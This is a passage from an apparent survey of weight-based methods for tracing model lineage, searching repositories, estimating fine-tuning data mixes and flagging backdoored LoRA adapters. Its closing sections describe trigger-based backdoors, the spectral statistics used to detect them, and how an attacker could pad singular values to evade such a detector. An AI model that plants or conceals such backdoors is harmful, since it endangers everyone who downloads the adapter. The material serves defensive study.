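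VAIL's fingerprint found more Qwen neighbours than expected for Nvidia's own base models, but Cisco's did not. Nvidia has used Qwen models to generate training data, so Nvidia's models may have learned to behave like Qwen without inheriting its weights. Chang and colleagues mention this kind of explanation but can't distinguish it from the effects of differences between the catalogues and methods.

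Cisco's study concludes that a model's publisher and country do not reliably predict its technical lineage. Nvidia's documentation shows that they can mislead, since this one American company has released models with both Chinese and American ancestors. The study does not measure how often this happens across publishers, nor does it show that a Qwen-based model is unsafe or that Alibaba has any access to it. A rule about who can read a hospital's data should depend on who hosts the model, while a rule about inherited flaws should depend on the model's weights and training.

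### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

Huawei released the weights of its language model Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025. Four days later, a group called HonestAGI posted the paper by Yoon and colleagues on the code-sharing site GitHub. The paper argued that Huawei had made the model by "upcycling" Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Upcycling means copying an ordinary model's weights into a mixture of experts and training the result further.

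The main evidence was how the standard deviation of the attention weights changed from layer to layer. The correlations between the two models were 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output. The average was 0.927, compared with 0.3 to 0.7 for most other pairs. The feed-forward matrices had similar patterns, and Yoon and colleagues had found that the attention pattern survived a known case of upcycling.

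Critics' second piece of evidence was a line in Huawei's published code, "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" (zhangxinyue, 2025). The line shows that Huawei reused some of Qwen's code, but not that it copied Qwen's weights, because a developer can run borrowed code on weights trained from scratch.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied*, 2025) and that it was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. The lab acknowledged that some basic components drew on open-source code (Yicai Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*) and said it had followed the licences. The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found a copy in a web archive (*Huawei pushes back on AI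 model plagiarism claims*).

Later research weakened the central argument. Chen and colleagues scored 27 unrelated pairs of models in this way. Six scored above 0.9, and the highest reached 0.956, so between one and six unrelated pairs scored higher than Pangu and Qwen, at 0.927. The ranking formula (k + 1) / (n + 1) gives a p-value between 2/28 and 7/28, or 0.07 to 0.25. The Pangu and Qwen score therefore does not look exceptional, although this comparison is rough because some models appear in more than one of the 27 pairs.

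The score is also lower than expected for an ordinary derivative, since all 20 of Chen and colleagues' pairs with a shared base scored at least 0.997. Very long further training might explain the gap. Pangu's was long, though Yoon and colleagues give it as 13 trillion tokens in one place and 15 trillion in another. The result therefore fits either a heavily retrained derivative or an independent model with a similar recipe.

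Other analysts, including GhostSpec's developers, were cautious. Zhang and Goldstein list Pangu among models "of unclear origin" and warn that they did not design their method for making direct accusations. Bin Adil and Aamir cite the dispute as an example of why scores need context, because people argued over the figure of 0.927 for days before anyone compared it with the scores of unrelated pairs.

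The evidence justified a closer comparison of the weights and a request for Huawei's early checkpoints. It could not support the paper's claims that Huawei had fabricated parts of its technical report and that core contributors probably knew. A correlation between layers does not show what anyone knew. Qwen2.5-14B's licence allows reuse, so even proof of derivation would not have made the reuse illegal in itself. The remaining issues would have been whether Huawei gave the required notices and whether its account of the training was true.

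### Solar and Palmyra in 2026

A similar accusation in South Korea collapsed within days. The startup Upstage had entered its model Solar Open 100B in a government programme that required participants to train from scratch. Ko Suk-hyun, head of the startup Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage had derived the model from GLM-4.5-Air, made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. His evidence was the cosine similarity between the two models' normalization weights, which was 96.8% according to the news site KoreaTechDesk, or 0.99 according to Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*.

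Such figures are normal for unrelated models. Normalization weights are mostly positive numbers of similar size, so any two lists of them point in roughly the same direction. For example, the lists (0.9, 1.1, 1.0) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although one goes up where the other goes down. Subtracting the average of 1 from each entry leaves (−0.1, 0.1, 0) and (0.1, −0.1, 0), and the correlation between them is −1.

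Sionic AI repeated its analysis with this correction and withdrew its technical conclusion. The correlation between Solar and GLM was only about 0.01, compared with about 0.02 between GLM and Microsoft's unrelated Phi-3.5-MoE, and nearly 1 between GLM and INTELLECT-3, a known derivative. Layers at the same depth in Solar and GLM were also hardly more alike than layers at different depths. Normalization weights make up less than 0.0002% of a model this size, so Sionic AI recommends using broader fingerprints before deciding either way.

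Upstage presented a different kind of evidence, its training logs and saved checkpoints, at a public session on 2 January 2026, KoreaTechDesk reported. The error in the logs started high and gradually fell, as expected for a model with random starting weights, whereas a fine-tuned copy would normally start with a low error. The science ministry, which judges originality by random initialization and a complete training record, planned a further check before its evaluation in mid-January. Early checkpoints are especially useful for comparison with the alleged parent in such a check, because long training can obscure any connection.

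Another case from 2026 is harder to settle because the evidence comes only from outputs. The company Writer sells Palmyra X5 as its own model and has not named a base. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares the probabilities of models' one-word answers and puts Palmyra X5 at a distance of 0.141 from Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, almost the same as the typical distance between two samples from the same model (0.140). *Forty Questions* (2026) tested models with 96 questions and found that these two were each other's closest match.

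This is a strong lead, but neither paper claims derivation. Writer's service charges for 243 tokens of input when a user sends a one-line question, so it probably adds instructions that could affect the answers. Output fingerprints can also point to the wrong family. Nvidia's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-v1.5 is a documented Llama derivative, but *One Token Is Enough* found its answers closer to Qwen's than to any Llama model's. At the cut-off where the method's false-match and missed-match rates are equal, both are 7.3%, which would mean 73,000 false matches among a million unrelated models.

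*Forty Questions* reports that by October 2026, Writer had named GLM-5.2 as the base of Palmyra X5's successor but had not named one for X5. Access to the weights would allow a much stronger test. Without it, auditors can only gather more evidence from outputs. *Identifying Provenance of Generative Text-to-Image Models*, by Ha, Ding and colleagues, describes a system that does this for image generators. It sends a model detailed prompts and compares the features of its pictures with those of pictures from known base models. It then uses a statistical test to determine whether the developer trained the model from scratch or fine-tuned one of those bases.

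### Identification without the maker's agreement

People who upload derivatives may want to remain anonymous, or to keep competitors from learning which base model and data produced a good result. Heo and colleagues acknowledge "unsanctioned identification of fine-tuned derivatives" as a risk of their method, MVProbe. They reply that it uses only voluntarily shared public checkpoints and does not recover the training data.

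The first part of this reply is convincing for ancestry. Anyone who publishes a modified copy of Alder gives Alder's developer the means to recognise it, and the developer has a legitimate interest in whether people follow the licence. Keeping the parent secret would also prevent users from learning about inherited flaws. However, the person who uploads a file may not have the right to share it, as the leak of Miqu-70B showed.

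The reply is weaker for fine-tuning data. MVProbe is designed to predict which categories the training examples belonged to, though it does not reproduce the examples themselves. A similar probe for language models might show that ClinicChat was trained on hospital records that the uploader may have had good reason to keep confidential and that the patients never agreed to share. An audit that only needs to identify the parent model can leave out the question of what data was used for fine-tuning.

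Mistakes also affect developers who have copied nothing. Zhang and colleagues warn in their AttnDiff paper that wrong attributions could lead to unjustified legal accusations and discourage open collaboration, and they recommend human review alongside the technical tests. A fair review would let the developer respond before publication, because Upstage shared its logs and Sionic AI corrected its analysis only after the accusation was public.

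## Searching repositories and checking model quality from weights

Most visitors to a model repository want a model for a particular job. Someone who needs an image generator that draws Siamese cats well, for example, has to rely on titles, tags and model cards, which are often missing. A probe that predicts a checkpoint's fine-tuning data from its weights could help, because it can also group checkpoints fine-tuned on similar data.

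### From classification to search

ProbeX, MVProbe and R-DSProbe condense a weight matrix into a short vector before predicting anything. For retrieval, a repository would store this vector for every checkpoint and answer a query by returning the checkpoints whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the query's. At 512 numbers per checkpoint and four bytes per number, vectors for all 3.19 million models on Hugging Face would take about 6.5 GB, which fits in a laptop's memory.

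A search of this kind starts from an example model. To let users type a description instead, Horwitz and colleagues trained ProbeX to match the text vectors of CLIP, a model that converts pictures and captions into vectors so that a picture and its caption end up close together. For each Stable Diffusion adapter in the training set, they adjusted ProbeX to raise the cosine similarity between the adapter's vector and the CLIP vector of its category name, and to lower the similarity to other category names. A new adapter with weights X then gets the label

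c* = argmax_c cos(e(X), t(c))

where e(X) is the adapter's vector and t(c) is the text vector for category c.

Suppose an adapter's vector is (0.8, 0.6), and the text vectors for "fox" and "tractor" are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8). The cosines are 0.96 and 0, so ProbeX labels the adapter "fox". If somebody adds "wolf" to the list of labels, with the vector (0.7, 0.7), its cosine is 0.99 and the label changes to "wolf", even if ProbeX wasn't trained on any wolf adapters. An ordinary classifier can't do this because its list of labels is fixed.

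Horwitz and colleagues tested this on 30 categories left out of training. ProbeX picked the right category for 89.8% of the adapters, compared with 3.3% for guessing and 70.6% for a linear classifier trained the same way. With 150 unseen categories and fewer training adapters per category, ProbeX was right 50.5% of the time, compared with 0.7% for guessing. Removing ProbeX's nonlinear step barely affected accuracy on categories from the training set, but accuracy on the 30 unseen ones fell to 56.4%.

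Stable Diffusion may be an unusually easy case. Horwitz and colleagues suspect that its cross-attention layers, which connect the picture to the caption, make it easier to match weights to text. The best layer in their tests was the query matrix W of one such layer, and the mathematics of training supports their explanation. The layer compares Wx, where x comes from the picture, with a key vector kⱼ for each token of the caption. The gradient of the loss L with respect to W is therefore

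∇_W L = Σⱼ gⱼ kⱼ xᵀ

where gⱼ is the gradient with respect to the score for token j. Every training step changes W along directions set by the caption's keys. The training captions used templates such as "a photo of a", presumably followed by the category name. If so, the adapters contain traces of the very word that the search looks for. An adapter whose maker used an invented word in the captions could be harder to find.

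Accuracy also depends on the text model. On the 30 unseen categories, it was 86.0% with OpenCLIP and 56.4% with BLIP2, two alternatives to CLIP. Stable Diffusion encodes captions with CLIP, which probably gives CLIP an advantage.

These tests also differ from a search because they rank category names for one adapter, while a search ranks adapters for one user's description. If some adapters have high cosines with every description, they could fill the top of the search results even though each adapter's best label is correct.

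### Results on Stable Diffusion adapters

The later probes improved most on the collection with 1,000 categories and only five adapters per category. The other collection has 200 categories and 25 adapters per category. The table shows how often each method picked the right category name.

| Collection and test | Names to choose from | Guessing | ProbeX (Horwitz and colleagues) | ProbeX (Heo and colleagues) | MVProbe (Heo and colleagues) | R-DSProbe (Shin and colleagues) |
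|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 categories, seen in training | 170 | 0.6% | 97.3% | 98.5% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 200 categories, held out | 30 | 3.3% | 89.8% | 94.0% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| 1,000 categories, seen in training | 850 | 0.1% | 29.6% | 35.8% | 97.9% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 categories, held out | 150 | 0.7% | 50.5% | 52.4% | 98.0% | 98.5% |

In the larger collection, ProbeX did better on held-out categories than on familiar ones, probably because it had 150 names to choose from instead of 850.

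R-DSProbe has a small advantage over MVProbe in the larger collection. When Shin and colleagues ran both methods themselves, R-DSProbe reduced the error rate from 2.0% to 1.0% on seen categories and from 2.9% to 1.5% on held-out ones. But in the smaller collection, the difference was within the variation between training runs. An adapter's product BA is already a displacement, so subtracting the base has no effect here and the whole gain comes from the learned reference.

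The held-out results are somewhat optimistic. Shin and colleagues saved versions of the probe during training and kept the one that performed best on a validation set. For the larger collection, 133 of the held-out categories appeared in both the validation and test sets. The probe never trained on adapters from those categories, but they influenced which version was kept. Shin and colleagues acknowledge this and say they followed MVProbe's procedure, so the same caution applies to MVProbe's results.

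Heo and colleagues also tested retrieval directly by checking whether a test adapter's nearest neighbour belonged to the same category. In the larger collection, it did for 21.2% of adapters with ProbeX and 94.0% with MVProbe, compared with about 0.1% for a random neighbour. Using five neighbours instead of one lowered the figures to 13.2% and 88.0%. Some decline is unavoidable, since an adapter in a category of five has only four possible matches. In the smaller collection, the nearest neighbour was in the same category for 98.6% of adapters with ProbeX and 99.8% with MVProbe.

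The adapters also support MVProbe's second-order views more strongly than the image classifiers did. On one layer in the larger collection, ProbeX identified 9.4% of the seen categories, and MVProbe's two first-order views together identified 9.8%. Using all four views raised this to 89.4%. Most of the useful information came from the row products XXᵀ, which distinguished same-category pairs of adapters from other pairs with an AUROC of 0.995. The column products XᵀX reached only 0.507, close to chance. On that layer, the category seems to have much more effect on which output directions fine-tuning changes than on which input directions it changes.

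### Finding models that do not belong

A nearest-neighbour search always returns something, even if the repository has nothing suitable. A one-class test instead checks whether a checkpoint belongs to a given group. It measures the average distance from the checkpoint to its k nearest neighbours among known members and rejects the checkpoint if that distance is too large. This could identify an adapter in a repository that is tagged "Siamese cat" but was trained on something else.

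Horwitz and colleagues ran the test on the 30 held-out categories of the smaller collection, treating each in turn as the group. The AUROC for ProbeX rose from 0.698 with one neighbour to 0.792 with all known members. Even at 0.792, any cut-off would produce many errors. Raw weights gave about 0.50, no better than guessing.

Heo and colleagues report that MVProbe reached 100% accuracy in the smaller collection and 99.99% in the larger one with a single neighbour, compared with 81.5% and 73.2% for ProbeX. But they don't report the accuracy expected by chance, which depends on the makeup of the test set. A method that rejects every adapter would be right 99.5% of the time if the test set had equal numbers of adapters from 200 categories and only one category counted as the group, but only 50% of the time if members and outsiders were equally common. MVProbe did better than ProbeX, but these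 accuracies don't show how many false alarms it would raise in a repository.

### Filling in missing documentation

A repository could use the same predictions to suggest text for empty model cards. R-DSProbe's 99.0% accuracy on 850 categories would be good enough if every undocumented adapter belonged to one of them. If only 300 of 1,000 such adapters did, and the rest depicted particular people or painting styles, R-DSProbe would label about 297 of the 300 correctly and mislabel the other 700, so only about 30% of the new cards would be right.

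Rejecting outsiders first would help a lot. If a one-class test accepted 95% of the 300 and 5% of the 700, the repository would add about 320 labels, about 282 (88%) of them correct. The documentation's quality would then depend more on the rejection test than on the classifier's reported accuracy.

Image classifiers are harder to document because each one has many training classes, and even R-DSProbe usually gets some of them wrong. A model card could present these predictions only as suggestions for the uploader to confirm.

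For language models, Delta Activations offers another way to search by fine-tuning subject, though it requires running both the model and its base.

### Predicting accuracy without test data

Users also want to know how well a model works. Unterthiner and colleagues' summary statistics predicted the accuracy of small image classifiers with an R² of at least 0.984. This doesn't mean that a repository could rank its fine-tuned models equally well, because R² depends on how much the models differ. The typical prediction error is

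spread of accuracies × √(1 − R²)

If accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, an R² of 0.984 corresponds to an error of about 1.9 points. That is small enough to separate failed training runs from successful ones. But the accuracies of competing derivatives of a good base model may have a standard deviation of only 1 point. With the same 1.9-point error, R² would be about −2.6, so predicting the average for every model would be more accurate.

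Such a predictor also needs test results to learn from, and its predictions apply to that kind of test. A predictor trained on results from exam questions would not show how well ClinicChat handles a hospital's own letters. Where suitable test data exists, running the model is more reliable. Predictions from weights would be most useful for sorting large numbers of uploads that nobody has the resources to run, for example to set aside those whose training probably failed.

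### Recovering the mix of training data

Two models fine-tuned on the same sources can behave differently because their developers combined the sources in different proportions. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, estimate these proportions from a base model, its fine-tuned version and a small labelled sample from each possible source. The method has four steps:

1. Create 15 intermediate models between the base θ₀ and the fine-tuned model θ₁, for example by linear interpolation: θₜ = (1 − αₜ)θ₀ + αₜθ₁, with αₜ between 0 and 1.
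2. For each labelled example i and each intermediate model, compute the gradient gᵢ of the loss. This shows how training on the example would change the weights.
3. Measure how far that change would move the model towards θ₁, using mᵢₜ = ⟨−gᵢ, vₜ⟩ / ‖vₜ‖, where vₜ = θ₁ − θₜ. Put the scores on a common scale and average them for each source.
4. Convert the averages to proportions that add up to 1, either with a fixed formula (softmax) or with a small neural network trained on models whose proportions are known.

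Suppose the direction to the fine-tuned model is v = (3, 4), which has length 5. An example from a medical textbook would change the weights by (1, 2), and one from a chat log would change them by (2, −1). Their scores are (3 + 8)/5 = 2.2 and (6 − 4)/5 = 0.4. The textbook example points much more closely towards the fine-tuned model, which suggests that textbooks made up more of the training data.

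Huang and colleagues tested this on two small language models, BERT and GPT-2-small, with four text collections. They treated each class in a collection, such as sports news or five-star reviews, as a separate source. For each collection, they fine-tuned 40 copies of each model on 5,000 examples per copy, varying the proportions of the sources. They used 32 of the 40 copies to train the network in step 4 and the other eight to test it, rotating the groups so that every copy was used for testing once.

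The main alternative method was membership inference, which is meant to identify individual training examples by how much fine-tuning lowered their loss. The table shows the average error in percentage points. For example, an estimate of 45%, 32% and 23% for true proportions of 50%, 30% and 20% would have an average error of 3.3 points.

| Collection | Always guessing equal shares | BERT, membership inference | BERT, WARP | GPT-2, membership inference | GPT-2, WARP |
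|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (3 classes) | 22.0 | 7.4 | 8.7 | 21.4 | 10.6 |
| AG News (4) | 17.9 | 8.4 | 3.4 | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| Yelp (5) | 14.9 | 6.4 | 2.3 | 9.1 | 12.9 |
| Yahoo (10) | 6.9 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| Average | 15.4 | 6.3 | 4.6 | 14.1 | 10.4 |

WARP's average error is about a quarter lower than that of membership inference for both models, but each method had the lower error in four of the eight comparisons. For GPT-2 on Yahoo, WARP was hardly better than guessing 10% for every class. The softmax version, which needs no training models, had an average error of 8.6 points for BERT, worse than membership inference, and 12.7 for GPT-2.

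Interpolated models worked better than real checkpoints saved during fine-tuning, which gave average errors of 7.4 points for BERT and 12.1 for GPT-2 with the same kind of network. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because real training paths are noisier. The result is useful for repositories because uploaders rarely publish intermediate checkpoints. The method's error changed little when GPT-2 trained for longer on AG News, going from 13.0 points after nine passes through the data to 12.4 after eighteen.

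WARP needs 2,500 labelled examples and must run the model to compute gradients, so it is not a pure weight method. It also assumes that the list of sources is complete. An investigator could give it samples of discharge letters, medical textbooks and chat logs to estimate what went into ClinicChat. If the uploader had also used insurance claims, the three estimated proportions would still add up to 100%.

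The classes in these collections may also be easier to tell apart than real data sources. If the models were trained to predict the class, a common class could directly affect the weights of the output layer. Huang and colleagues leave larger language models, which are trained on dozens of sources in several stages, to future work.

### Flagging backdoored adapters

A backdoor is hard to find by running a model, because the tester doesn't know which input triggers it. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) look for signs of a backdoor in an adapter's weights. They expect a backdoor to concentrate the weight change in a few directions, because it is usually a simple rule, such as writing "HACKED" whenever the input contains "cf".

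The method computes five statistics for the change BA to each of the four attention matrices in one layer: the largest singular value, the spectral energy, the largest singular value's share of the sum of all the singular values, the entropy of the singular values, and the kurtosis of the entries. For example, singular values of 8, 1 and 1 give a largest share of 0.8 and an entropy of 0.64, while the more even values 4, 3 and 3 give 0.4 and 1.09. A logistic regression combines the 20 statistics into a single score.

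Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a separate backdoor detector for each of three language models with 2 to 3 billion parameters: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. For each model, they made 400 harmless and 100 backdoored adapters to train the detector, and 50 of each to test it. The trigger was either "cf" or the phrase "Important update:", and 1% to 5% of a backdoored adapter's training examples contained the attack. Each detector correctly classified all 100 of its test adapters.

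The test adapters were new but of the same types as the training adapters. Both triggers appeared in the training set, and the harmless test adapters came from four of the eight datasets used for training. The test therefore doesn't show what would happen with a different attack or an unfamiliar type of harmless adapter. For instance, a harmless adapter that makes a model answer only "yes" or "no" also teaches a simple rule, so it might look suspicious.

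The useful statistics also varied between model families. Kurtosis was the best single statistic for Llama, with an average AUROC of 0.979. The largest singular value's share was best for Qwen, and entropy was best for Gemma. Spectral energy was the weakest in all three families, at 0.57 to 0.61. Some statistics could be higher for backdoored adapters in one family and lower in another.

That last result is hard to reconcile with *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), which reports that simple measures of the size of BA perfectly separated backdoored from clean adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B. That study covered 196 matrices (seven in each of 28 layers) rather than four. Size also depends on the learning rate and the length of training, so perfect separation in one set of adapters could partly reflect how the researchers trained them.

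A detector that makes no errors in a small test could still produce many false alarms when used to scan a repository. If it raises no false alarms on 50 harmless adapters, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 6% (the 95% upper limit). *Position* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2026) counts over 22,000 LoRA adapters for the LLaMA family alone as of 2025. At a 6% rate, scanning that many adapters would produce roughly 1,300 false alarms. Estimating the rate well enough for such a scan would require testing the detector on thousands of harmless adapters.

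Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume the attacker is not trying to evade the detector. An attacker who knew the method could add a large change in a direction that ordinary inputs hardly use. For example, turning singular values of 8, 1 and 1 into 8, 8, 1 and 1 would lower the largest value's share of the total from 0.8 to 0.44 without removing the backdoor.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training so that it answers requests its base would refuse. Weight analysis is less useful here than for backdoors, because this damage usually shows up without a secret trigger. A repository could run a standard set of harmful requests on the base and the derivative and compare how often each refuses. A weight-based check could still help decide which models to test first, but a detector trained on backdoors may not find lost refusals, because the two may change the weights differently.

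### Before a repository relies on these tools

Researchers trained all of the models in these studies for experiments, and none was an ordinary upload. The retrieval results come from adapters that one group trained with the same rank, one subject per adapter, and 450 to 700 steps. People who upload adapters choose other ranks, mix several subjects, merge adapters and write their own captions. For language models, the weight-based results above cover data proportions in two models of just over 100 million parameters and backdoors in models of up to 3 billion.

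A repository could test the tools on real uploads without much new training. It could take models whose cards describe the fine-tuning data, hide the cards, and compare the tools' predictions with what the uploaders wrote. The training and test models should come from different uploaders, because otherwise a probe could score well by recognising one person's usual settings. Documented models may still differ from undocumented ones, so somebody would also have to investigate a random sample of uploads without cards.

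Each Model Tree also needs its own probes, and vectors from separately trained probes are not directly comparable. A text search could get around this by comparing the typed description with each tree's vectors separately, then merging the results. It would also have to adjust the scores, since a cosine of 0.6 might be a strong match in one tree and a weak one in another.

The accuracy a tool needs depends on how much harm its mistakes can do. A user can try ten search results and ignore the bad ones, so a search tool could be useful well before it is reliable enough to write model cards. A false backdoor warning can damage an uploader's reputation, and a missed backdoor can harm everyone who downloads the adapter. When checking for backdoors, a repository should treat the weight score as a reason to run further tests, and should not present a low score as proof that an adapter is safe.
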